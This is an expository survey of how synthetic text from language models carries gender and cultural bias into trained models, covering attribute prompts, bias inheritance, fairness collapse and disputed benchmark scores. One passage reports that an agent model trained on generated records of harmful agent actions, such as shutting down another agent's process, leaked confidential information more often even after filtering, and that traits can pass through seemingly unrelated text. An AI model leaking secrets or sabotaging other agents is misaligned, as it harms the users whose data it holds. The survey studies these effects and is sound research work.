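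Counts also miss people who never appear in the text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes stereotyping from erasure, in which a model given a vague prompt defaults to majority groups and omits others. Generated lists of group words can have similar gaps. For example, one of Han and colleagues' religious sets lacks "Muslim" and "Jewish".

### Writing the attributes into the prompt

Researchers usually get varied text by deciding in advance what should vary. In 2023, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues compared a plain request for a news article on a topic with a request that also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and location. ChatGPT generated possible values for these attributes, people selected the good ones, and a program drew a random combination for each article.

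The attributes made generated articles on the same topic less alike. Their average similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.47, compared with 0.36 for real articles. For Reddit-style posts, it fell from 0.82 to 0.47, compared with 0.26 for real posts. Vocabulary hardly grew, from 20,600 words to 21,400 for the news articles. The attributes also improved the text as training data. A BERT classifier of news topics was 75.5 per cent accurate when trained on articles generated without attributes, 81.3 per cent with attributes and 83.8 per cent with real articles. The attributes also helped on product reviews, but accuracy reached only 66.1 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for real reviews.

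Attributes also improved geographic balance. A classifier placed 68 per cent of the plain articles in North America and 0.7 per cent in Africa, while the articles with random locations were spread fairly evenly. However, the real articles were also mostly about North America. Balancing a corpus can therefore increase its distribution mismatch with the text a target model learned from, and a developer may have to accept this.

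For debiasing, the program could draw the group word and the occupation independently, or use every combination once. This gives the groups equal counts and equal occupational contexts without swapping. The generator still fills in everything the prompt leaves open, so it might describe women as resilient more often than men in the same job. Vérine and colleagues' results with gendered prompts suggest that this would often happen.

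Triaridis and colleagues have since automated the choice of attributes. In their method, a model compares small sets of real documents and lists how they differ. A program estimates how often these features occur together and samples a combination, and a generator writes a text that fits it. They tested this on weather reports written by GPT-5-mini for ten cities. A plain prompt produced 21 per cent of the weather combinations that occurred in real data from the following year. Putting all the example reports in the prompt raised this only to 24 per cent, while the new method reached 68 per cent.

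Another of their tests is more worrying for anyone who hopes to get variety by naming groups, because it suggests that telling a model who someone is does little to vary what that person does. Models had to imitate people asking for help with programming. Giving GPT-5.5 a ready-made description of the person lowered its coverage of real users' behaviour from 63 to 59 per cent, while giving it features of real conversations raised coverage to 78 per cent.

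The method would be a poor choice for debiasing if used unchanged, because a program that copies how features occur together in real text will also copy the stereotypes. If most nurses in the source are women, most of the generated ones will be too. A developer could instead assign the demographic group at random and draw all the other features from the real text. If that text were Wikipedia, the corpus would have Wikipedia's variety without its link between gender and occupation. The variety might also reduce the mismatch with BERT. I know of no test of this combination.

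### Choosing a generator for balanced clinical notes

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) held the method fixed and changed only the generator. The study trained a CLIP-based model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal images and clinical notes. Because this is an image-and-text model, the result may not carry over to the language models in the rest of the debiasing literature.

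A generator rewrote each note without the patient's race, gender, ethnicity, language or age, then wrote five versions with random values for some of these attributes. Training made the model represent versions of the same note similarly, so that the representations would reflect the disease and not the patient's demographics. Other parts of the training removed demographic information from the image representations.

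The researchers generated the notes with Llama, Qwen and Med42, which is adapted for medicine. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard deviations. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the model rates a random patient with glaucoma as more likely to have it than a random patient without. The parity gap is how much groups differ in how often the model predicts glaucoma, and the odds gap is how much they differ in true and false positive rates. Both gaps are averages over race, gender, ethnicity and language, and lower is fairer.

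| Generator | AUC | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 | 66.5 ± 7.0 | 5.5 ± 4.8 | 7.5 ± 6.0 |
| Llama | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 3.8 | 11.0 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen | 74.0 ± 3.0 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 |

The choice of generator changed both accuracy and fairness, and Med42, the medical model, gave the least accurate results. Elhabebe and colleagues chose Qwen as the best compromise. The fairness ranking is uncertain because each generator had only three runs and the results varied widely, so Med42's lead on the odds gap could easily be due to chance. The other settings may also have suited Qwen, which generated the notes used in the final method.

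The type of text mattered at least as much. Training that paired an original note with a version that had random attributes gave an AUC of 75.2 and an odds gap of 12.6. Pairing two random versions reduced the odds gap to 7.8 but also reduced AUC to 62.4. Pairing a neutral version with a random one gave the results for Qwen in the table.

The prompt also left the generator to choose attributes at random, which is risky because models choose story characters unevenly. If Llama added "female" to most notes and Qwen did not, the comparison would partly measure differences in the attributes they chose, not just the quality of their writing. A program could draw the attributes and give all three generators the same list, so that only the writing would differ.

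## How a generator's biases pass to the model trained on its text

The details that a generator adds on its own reflect the text it learned from, and a model trained on its sentences can learn those details too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this bias inheritance and have studied it in the most detail, in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is larger than most of the models in debiasing experiments.

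### Replacing human text with generated text

The experiments start with human-written examples and replace some of them with generated ones. If D is the whole training set and D_a is the generated part, the bias ratio is

γ = |D_a| / |D|

Despite its name, γ measures only the proportion of generated examples, not how biased they are. Li and colleagues used ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. At 0, the model trains on human text alone, the kind of control that Görge and colleagues found missing from many debiasing studies. The generated text came from Llama, which was also the model being trained.

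For gender bias, the human text was 3,600 biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers of men and women in each of six professions. Llama generated the replacements, each about 100 words, from prompts that varied in three ways. Each prompt described one person (contextual) or compared two (contrastive). It gave one attribute, such as gender (single), or several (intersectional), and either stated them (explicit) or gave only a name (implicit). Because a name usually suggests both gender and culture, implicit prompts were always intersectional, which left six types of prompt instead of eight.

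| Type of prompt | Example of what it requests |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at the same university; a biography of the outstanding one |
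| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with ages and cultures added |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only two names |

A neutral prompt asked for a biography of a professor, say, and gave no other information about the person.

The trained model then performed three tasks. It identified the professions in 1,800 real biographies, recommended salaries for people described in real biographies, and chose whom to hire from a list of eight names, one male and one female from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). The hiring prompt stated that all eight candidates had similar qualifications.

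The training examples for cultural bias were 2,833 questions from international opinion surveys. Llama answered some as a person influenced by one of the four cultures, and for others it picked which of two people would agree more with a statement. The tests covered story writing and the detection of hate speech, insults and similar content in 16 collections of text.

### What Llama learned from its own text

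Generated biographies raised the accuracy of profession labels for men and lowered it for women, at every ratio and with every type of prompt. The contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts had the strongest effects. These changes narrowed the gap between the groups, because the model had been better at classifying women. Li and colleagues describe the gap as widening, but their charts show accuracy of roughly 80 to 82 per cent for men and 84.5 to 87 per cent for women. The averages may still hide larger gaps in individual professions.

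The salary results are clearer evidence of a growing disparity. Recommended salaries rose for both genders, but rose more for men, whose salaries were already higher. This happened with every type of prompt except the contrastive implicit one.

In hiring, the model chose Spanish candidates, especially men, more often after training and Arabic candidates less often. The neutral prompt led to the largest disparities even though it mentioned neither gender nor culture, possibly because Llama had to invent names for the people it described. If many of those names were Spanish and few were Arabic, the training text would have associated the professions with Spanish names. The study does not report how often each kind of name appeared.

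With the neutral prompt, Llama also wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. Even so, accuracy for women fell and men gained more in salary. A developer therefore can't use the number of men and women in a generated corpus to predict which group will benefit.

In the cultural experiments, replacing 10 or 20 per cent of the human answers with generated ones generally improved performance on tasks less directly related to bias, such as detecting spam and offensive language. On tasks directly related to bias, such as detecting misogyny and homophobia, even small amounts of generated text lowered performance, and larger amounts lowered it further. Most of these changes were no more than a few points. In the stories, negative adjectives became less common for characters with Spanish names but more common for those with Arabic names when generated answers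 made up 20 or 50 per cent of the training set.

Li and colleagues also ran five rounds of training, mixing newly sampled human biographies with neutral generated ones each time. Even with new human text in every round, accuracy fell for both men and women. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, by a few thousand dollars at most, and hiring outcomes for Arabic candidates steadily worsened.

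### Other models drift in other directions

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini shifted in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the 89,600 biographies they trained it on with generated ones, its hiring recommendations and salaries rose for women and fell for men. They suggest that OpenAI's fairness training had made the model favor underrepresented groups, and that training on its own text strengthened this tendency. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with GPT-4o-mini choosing women about three-quarters of the time at the start. Men's salaries appear to have started higher, so the same shift narrowed the salary gap.

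As with Llama, training four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a set in which half the text was generated widened the salary gap in favor of men and reduced the share of women hired. The salary gap was generally wider in the larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, shifted in favor of women on both tasks.

A model can therefore inherit a bias other than the traditional stereotype. This matters when choosing a generator for a debiasing corpus, because many newer models overrepresent women in stories while still associating occupations with gender in stereotyped ways. Text from such a generator could make a target model favor women in hiring but leave its associations between gender and occupation unchanged. However, the models in these experiments learned from their own text, and Li and colleagues leave for future work whether BERT would inherit GPT-4o-mini's preferences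 in the same way.

### Three differences between generated and human text

Li and colleagues looked for causes in three kinds of misalignment, including values and gender balance. Llama's answers to the survey questions often differed from those of real people, and they differed more for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones. The neutral prompt also produced unequal numbers of men and women.

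The third is distribution mismatch. When the researchers plotted Llama's internal vectors for human and generated examples, the two mostly formed separate clusters. The exception was the cultural text from contextual explicit prompts, where the human and generated examples had nearly identical questions and differed only in their answers. Yet Llama still became worse at the tasks directly related to bias. Generated text can therefore be harmful even when its vectors are similar to those of human text. This agrees with the theory of negative transfer, in which different answers to the same inputs are a separate source of error.

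These are plausible causes, but the experiments don't isolate any of them. To test the second, a developer could balance the genders in the neutral biographies and train again. Balancing probably wouldn't be enough, because men's accuracy rose and women's fell even when the prompts specified gender. Differences in how Llama describes men and women, such as the narrower range of its biographies of women, probably matter too.

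### Three remedies and where they helped

The simplest remedy, which Li and colleagues call the token-based method, puts a warning that the text may contain bias before each generated example. It relies on the model treating text differently when it follows such a warning. The mask-based method removes information about groups by replacing names and cultural labels with a mask and changing "he" or "she" to "they".

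The loss-based method leaves the text alone and adds a term to the training loss:

L_align = (E_human[φ(x, y)] − E_generated[φ(x, y)])²

Here φ(x, y) is the model's vector for a question x and its answer y, and E is the average over all the human examples or all the generated ones. The term is the squared distance between the two averages, so training pushes the model to represent both kinds of text alike.

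| Task | Warning | Mask | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling professions | Best overall, but weaker at small ratios | Helped least | Helped most with contrastive explicit and neutral text |
| Recommending salaries | Helped with several types of prompt at every ratio | Weak, especially at high ratios | Best in nearly all cases |
| Recommending whom to hire | Small gain, only at 5% | Weak | Best, mainly at 5 to 20% |
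| Detecting bias and abuse | Little effect | Small gains, mainly at 5% | Helped with contrastive explicit text |
| Writing stories | Helped only with contrastive explicit text | Some gains at 5 and 10% | Slight gains with intersectional text |

No method always worked, and none helped much with detecting bias and abuse when the generated answers came from contextual single explicit prompts. The researchers tried only the warning and the mask on GPT-4o-mini. Both raised the salaries it recommended for men in almost every case, and masking also led it to choose men more often, but a gap remained.

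Comparing averages is also a weak test of similarity. Suppose each text's vector were a single number, with half the human biographies at −1 and half at +1. If every generated biography were at 0, both averages would be 0 and so would the loss, even though the generated biographies had no variety.

Two of the remedies would also weaken a debiasing corpus. Masking turns "He is a nurse" into "They are a nurse", which no longer contradicts the stereotype. The alignment loss would reduce the intended part of the mismatch along with the unintended part. A developer could limit the first effect by masking only details irrelevant to the correction, and the second by aligning the contexts but not the group words and associated words. Li and colleagues conclude that remedies applied only during training are insufficient for subtle biases, and that the generation process needs careful design.

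### Model collapse

Inherited bias can accumulate if a model repeatedly learns from generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models that occurs when developers train each new generation on more and more generated data. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1 per cent of the biographies of midwives that a model writes are about men. A sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no men, and a model trained on that sample would have no examples of male midwives. People who contradict a stereotype are often rare cases, so the same process could strengthen stereotypes.

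Human text slows or prevents the decline. According to work surveyed in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, but a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a result that test error stays bounded if developers keep the real data alongside the accumulating generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1 per cent of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These two results are compatible because test error can stop falling without rising.

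The risk may be greatest for groups with little text of their own. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper on low-resource communities, argues that generated text can overwhelm a small body of real writing more easily than a large one. It also warns that automatic filters may remove authentic but unusual language, including words a group has reclaimed.

Developers normally train on a debiasing corpus once, so full collapse is unlikely. The first round of a collapse experiment is therefore the most relevant to debiasing, although later rounds produce more dramatic results.

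### A small model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios. The biographies were balanced across 28 professions but not by gender.

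From there the experiment had three regimes. In human-only training, the model kept training on the same human biographies. In recursive training, it wrote a new set of biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process from its updated state. In iterative regeneration, the latest model also wrote each new set, but each round of training restarted from the same early version of the model. Changes could therefore accumulate across rounds in the text but not in the parameters.

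The researchers generated text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the opening of a human-written biography. In few-shot generation, the model received three human-written biographies from a profession and generated a new one.

Before the main experiment, they compared the generated text with human writing at four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. At low temperatures, the seeded text had a narrower vocabulary than human text and stayed too close in meaning to its opening. To measure this closeness, they used

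ΔW = W(generated continuations, openings) − W(human continuations, openings)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of sentence vectors. A negative ΔW means that the model's continuations stray less from the openings than people's do. It was negative in most settings, but at a temperature of 1.2 the continuations of longer openings wandered further than human ones.

Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave the text closest to human writing, and at 0.9 the vocabulary was nearly as varied as in human text. Few-shot text at 0.9 was similarly varied but further from human biographies in meaning. The researchers chose a temperature of 0.9 and openings of 30 tokens, so the model wrote only about half of each seeded biography. This was a reasonable effort to avoid poor text, so any increase in bias was not simply the result of a bad temperature setting.

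In the bias test, the model chose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The opportunity gap is the root mean square, across the 28 professions, of the difference between men and women in how often the model chose correctly. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, tested general ability. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

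The table compares human-only training with the two kinds of recursive training. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies.

| Further rounds | Human: gap | Human: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 40.31 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 38.19 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
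| 3 | 12.44 | 36.29 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 34.57 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | – | – | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

In the seeded version, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 points over five rounds, while perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues conclude from such results that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this fairness collapse.

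Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gap over the five seeded rounds. The recognition gap favoring male attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49 points, and the gap favoring female nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8. The model chose between "attorney" and "paralegal", and between "nurse" and "physician", so it was increasingly following familiar stereotypes by labelling female attorneys as paralegals and male nurses as physicians.

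### Does fairness fail first?

The falling perplexity is weak evidence that the model kept its language ability. Proskurina and colleagues measured it on the text the model had just trained on. In the recursive and iterative regimes, that text came from the model or a close relative, so it was easy to predict. Perplexity also fell in human-only training, from 16.07 to 12.01, while the model's MMLU score declined. A better test would be perplexity on human biographies the model had never trained on.

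The MMLU score also soon fell. In the seeded version it dropped from 42.14 to 32.08, a loss of more than half the model's margin above guessing. Training only on human text lowered the score almost as much. After four further rounds, it was 34.57 with human text and 33.82 with seeded text, so most of the loss seems to come from repeated training on biographies, regardless of who wrote them.

The opportunity gap, by contrast, stayed between 11 and 13 points in later rounds of human-only training but was 20.37 after four further rounds of seeded training. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it separates the effect of generated text from that of further training. The gap also supports a narrower version of the claim about timing. After one seeded round, it had grown by 2.7 points while MMLU scores had hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability at that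 stage would have missed the increase in bias.

The few-shot version is harder to reconcile with steadily growing bias. The gap reached 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45, almost where it started. By then the MMLU score was at the level of guessing, and accuracy at choosing professions had fallen from 80.05 to 71.66 per cent. A model that is losing the ability to tell two professions apart can have a small gap because it is equally inaccurate for both genders. If it always chose "attorney" over "paralegal", for instance, it would be right about every attorney of either gender, and the gap for attorneys would be zero. Something similar may explain why that gap fell from 43.8 points to 0.2 in these rounds.

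Iterative regeneration avoids much of this problem because the model restarts each time. After five rounds, the gap was 17.92 with seeded text and 18.90 with few-shot text, while MMLU scores were still 39.14 and 37.31. Much of the increase came in the first round, when the gaps were 17.51 and 16.39. So a single round of training on generated text can increase bias, even when the model keeps most of its general ability.

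Training on human text can widen the gap too. The first round of training on human biographies raised Qwen's gap by 2.9 points, from 10.32 to 13.18, about as much as the first round of recursive training on generated text did. Unlike further training on generated text, further training on human text did not widen the gap again.

Two other tests of bias show different trends. Bias on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020 in the recursive seeded version. On the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, SS rose from 57.81 to 61.25 in the first round but ended at 55.63, closer to the ideal than at the start. Neither test has human-only results, so it is unclear how much of the change came from generated text.

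### What these studies imply for a debiasing corpus

Neither study used text written to reduce bias. Li and colleagues designed prompts to bring out the generator's biases, and Proskurina and colleagues asked for ordinary biographies. Their results therefore can't show that a debiasing corpus makes a model more biased, or how well deliberate corrections, such as sentences about male nurses, would work despite whatever else the generator puts into the text.

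Ordinary generated text is not neutral, even when the prompt does not mention gender, so any detail that a developer leaves to the generator could carry a bias into a debiasing corpus. The target model might then improve on gender and occupation but become more biased in some other way. For example, Llama's hiring choices changed between cultures after it was trained on biographies generated from a prompt that did not mention culture.

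To test this transfer directly, a developer could have two generators with different biases write debiasing corpora from the same prompts. The developer would then train a copy of the same target model on each corpus and measure the targeted bias and several others. If each copy's untargeted biases moved towards those of the generator that wrote its corpus, the corpora would be passing on the generators' biases.

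*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) suggests that bias in generated text does not always keep growing. In its experiment, Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, started with 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". It wrote five new instructions from each, then five from each of those, and so on for three generations. The model was never retrained.

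One measure was the share of instructions whose vectors were clearly closer to male or to female examples. This share rose from 8.0 to 10.9 per cent when the starting set had little bias, but fell from 18.0 to 13.4 per cent and from 27.3 to 20.3 per cent for the two more biased sets. Kattamuri and colleagues infer that the share drifts towards a level characteristic of the model, about 11 to 13 per cent, though the most biased set was still well above that. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20.0 to 34.2 per cent in the least biased set and stayed near 54 per cent in the most biased one, so any such level on this measure would be much higher.

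When developers write a few balanced examples and have a generator expand them into a full corpus, the generator's own tendencies may make the corpus less balanced than the examples. It would therefore be safer to check the finished corpus than the examples.

Adding gender-swapped versions of the instructions seemed to greatly reduce bias. A classifier trained on the instructions had an average bias score of 0.207 without the swapped versions and 0.018 with them. Adding neutral instructions instead, to reach the same corpus size, gave 0.219, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. However, the score is the difference between the probabilities the classifier gives to "male" and "female", and a corpus with equal numbers of both would tend to bring these together whatever the sentences contained. The result confirms that swapping balances the text, but it is weaker evidence of how fair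 a language model trained on that text would be.

Removing the most stereotyped instructions barely changed the average score, which was 0.192, and the score doubled at the medium level of starting bias. Deleting the worst sentences does not necessarily remove a bias that is also present in the rest of the text.

### Traits that survive filtering

The clearest evidence that filtering can fail comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 generated records of agents at work, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. After training, the share of runs in which the model leaked confidential information in a test scenario rose from 4.6 to 24.9 per cent. Removing every harmful action from the records before training lowered this only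 to 24.6 per cent. With records that the generator had written as harmless from the start, the share was 15.5 per cent. The prompt given to the generator had evidently affected more of the text than just the harmful actions.

Leaking secrets is very different from stereotyping, and Llama's score on a gender-bias test fell by a similar amount whichever records it trained on. But two other papers make it harder to dismiss the possibility that social bias can also be passed on. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) studies how a model can pass on a bias through text that seems unrelated to it, which an ordinary content check would not catch. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that social stereotypes from a deliberately altered generator can also survive filtering, although text from an unaltered generator did not raise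 bias in the control experiments.

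## Whether the gains hold on practical tasks and in instruction-tuned models

Most of the evidence for debiasing corpora comes from stereotype scores (SS) and other intrinsic measures of BERT and GPT-2, not from practical tasks. Neither model was trained to follow requests, unlike the instruction-tuned models that people mostly use.

### Why a lower score may not mean fairer results

SS measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, not how strongly. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs, strongly in 50 and weakly in 10. Training that reverses only the 10 weak preferences brings SS to the ideal score of 50, even though the 50 strong ones remain.

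Developers also usually fine-tune a model like BERT on labelled examples of the task before they use it. If few of the surgeons in those examples are women, as in the Bias in Bios dataset, the model can relearn the association between surgeons and men that the debiasing corpus had weakened.

### Whether bias carries over to a task

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that bias in a language model carries over to the systems built on it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier evidence, most of which went against the hypothesis. Steed and colleagues (2022) and Kaneko and colleagues (2022) found that the intrinsic bias of masked models such as BERT poorly predicted their bias after fine-tuning on a task. A 2020 study found the opposite and reported that debiasing the original model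 could make the final system fairer. Delobelle and colleagues (2022) attributed the conflict to incompatibility between intrinsic and extrinsic measures.

Mackraz and colleagues therefore used one measure for both. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and adapted them by prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun referring to one of them, as in "The carpenter met the nurse before she went home". In half of the sentences, the grammar determines which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it with a pronoun of one gender than with the other, first using the model's ordinary word probabilities and then using multiple-choice prompts.

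The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher across occupations for every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher when the prompt asked the model to be fair or to be sexist. Prompting changed the size of the bias, however. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average difference fell from 36.9 points to 27.8 with a neutral prompt and 25.8 with one that asked for gender equality. With the neutral prompt, all of the improvement came from grammatically unambiguous sentences. On ambiguous sentences, the difference rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7.

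This is good evidence that a model's bias survives prompting, but it does not show that debiasing the model would help, because Mackraz and colleagues didn't debias any of the models. Both measurements also used the same sentences, which made a high correlation much more likely than it would be between CrowS-Pairs scores and bias in a hiring system. The paper also gives identical zero-shot results for Mistral and the smaller Llama, which looks like a copying error. But a model has far less opportunity to relearn a bias from a prompt than from fine-tuning, so a successful debiasing corpus might do more for a prompted assistant than for a fine-tuned BERT.

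Whether the gains hold is harder to judge in longer text. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and measures of bias in long answers to realistic requests, including requests for bedtime stories.

The task results for Context-CDA, which has Llama rewrite gender-swapped sentences, resemble the older findings on fine-tuned models. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* debiased BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned them on three tasks and compared the results for men and women. The tasks were classifying occupations in Bias in Bios, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating how similar two sentences are. Context-CDA beat plain CDA on sentence similarity with BERT, and the two performed about equally in the other five comparisons.

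Context-CDA's advantage in language ability also mostly disappeared after task training. Before that training, BERT's LMS was about ten points higher with Context-CDA than with plain CDA. Afterward, the Context-CDA version was more accurate at deciding whether a passage answers a question, but at best slightly more accurate on textual entailment and film-review sentiment. This supports Meade and colleagues' suspicion that task training restores the abilities a task requires.

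### Flawed test items

In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues catalogued pitfalls in bias benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, including items that leave unclear which stereotype they measure. This can happen with the StereoSet sentence about girls, which uses "determined" as the opposite of "soft" even though a person can be both. A model may also assign "soft" a higher probability because it is the more common word.

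Some researchers now repair or filter the tests before using them. To check a stereotype detector, Görge and colleagues used sentences from StereoSet, but removed items with known pitfalls and the anti-stereotyped sentences, which they considered too artificial, leaving 237 examples. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses a version of CrowS-Pairs in which other researchers had revised some of the English pairs. These changes make sense, but scores on a revised test are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

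Many newer studies use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, instead of or alongside sentence pairs. Its multiple-choice questions cover nine social categories. Some questions give too little information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell, while others give enough. A model shows bias if its answers follow the stereotype, particularly when the information is insufficient.

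### The same model with different scores

Results for the same model on the same test can differ between papers. The table compares gender scores from *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Fair-Gender, with those from the Context-CDA paper.

| Model | Source | StereoSet SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | Fair-Gender paper | 60.28 | 84.17 | 66.86 | 57.25 |
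| Original BERT | Context-CDA paper | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT with MABEL | Fair-Gender paper | 56.92 | 84.80 | 73.07 | 50.76 |
| BERT with MABEL | Context-CDA paper | 47.28 | 51.65 | 48.84 | 52.29 |

The two papers' LMS results differ by 4.3 points for the original BERT and by 33 points for BERT with MABEL, the method based on entailment pairs. In the first paper, MABEL slightly improves BERT's language ability, while in the second it leaves BERT barely better than random guessing.

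When MABEL's developers, He and colleagues, removed word prediction from the training, LMS fell much closer to the level reported in the Context-CDA paper. The Context-CDA team may therefore have tested a copy of MABEL that had lost its ability to predict words. If so, the low score is not evidence against the method itself.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. By ICAT, MABEL is the second-best method for BERT in the Fair-Gender paper and the worst in the Context-CDA paper. Context-CDA's ICAT of 66.48 is better than the score its own paper reports for the original BERT, but slightly worse than the score the Fair-Gender paper reports for the original BERT. Merging the two tables would therefore make Context-CDA look worse than no debiasing.

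A single table may also mix results from different sources. The Context-CDA paper reports an LMS of 77.46 for the original GPT-2 but 91.01 for a version debiased on Wikipedia. Debiasing is very unlikely to have raised LMS by more than 13 points. The 91.01 figure is the usual score for the original GPT-2 and probably comes from an earlier paper.

RoBERTa's scores before debiasing also differ between papers. Meade and colleagues measured a gender SS of 66.32 and an LMS of 88.93, while Yu and colleagues list 53.65 and 71.75. Yu and colleagues' SS is already so close to the unbiased score of 50 that there is little bias to remove, and Fair-Gender lowers it by only 0.11 points.

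Comparing each method with the original model in the same paper is safer. Measured this way, Context-CDA raised BERT's ICAT by 2.5 points and Fair-Gender raised it by about 8. But different test code might also affect the size of the improvement, so small differences between papers aren't enough to tell which method is better. To find out, someone would have to run all the debiased models through the same code.

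### Cleaning a human-written corpus

The four-component pipeline that Görge and colleagues published in December 2025 gives language models a smaller role. It starts with human-written text and uses the models to find and repair bias.

The first has GPT-4.1 list group words, which a person then checks. For gender, this left 142 pairs. The second counts these words and calculates how unevenly the text represents the groups:

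DR = ½ × Σ |share of group g − 1/M|

where M is the number of groups. The researchers used a sample of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia, which had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The male share was 71.6 per cent, so DR was 0.216. Equal representation would give 0, and the maximum for two groups is 0.5.

The third component removes strong stereotypes. A small language model flags possible stereotypes, and a larger model identifies features such as how broadly each flagged sentence generalizes. A formula turns these features into a score, and the program deletes sentences that score above a threshold. It deleted 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences that mentioned gender.

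The last component replaces sentences with gender-swapped versions, mostly changing male references to female ones because men were overrepresented. An ordinary version swaps words at random. A more careful one skips sentences that seem to be about politics or history, and uses a language model to choose most of the replacement words and check the result for grammatical and factual errors.

One person checked the decisions on 100 sentences from each version. The share of correct decisions rose from 40 per cent with ordinary swapping to 77 per cent with careful swapping for gender, from 23 to 78 per cent for age, and from 6 to 46 per cent for religion. Leaving a sentence unchanged also counted as correct if a swap would have been wrong, which helped the careful version. Careful swapping reduced DR for gender from 0.216 to 0.080, but DR for age only from 0.355 to 0.334, because the program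 changed just 1,306 sentences.

Görge and colleagues point out that writers mention gender routinely but usually mention age or religion only when it matters, so swapping one religion or age group for another often makes the sentence false or absurd. This is a good argument for generating new sentences about those groups, because a new sentence can describe a situation in which the person's religion could be different, while an edited one has to keep the original situation.

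The team then trained three models on the gender corpus. As with RedditBias, much of the apparent improvement also occurred with unchanged text, which gave Llama 3.1 8B its best results on both CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. Its CrowS-Pairs SS fell from 64.1 to 60.3 with unchanged text, 63.1 with ordinary swaps and 62.5 with careful swaps. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, its bias score fell from 0.112 to 0.016 with unchanged text, 0.056 with ordinary swaps and 0.077 with careful swaps.

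Their own test is more informative. The model completes openings such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 occupations, and a program counts the gendered words. The table shows the DR scores for Llama 3.1 8B, converted to the share of gendered words that were female.

| Training text | Jobs stereotyped as female | Jobs stereotyped as male | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
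| Unchanged | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Ordinary swaps | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Careful swaps | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

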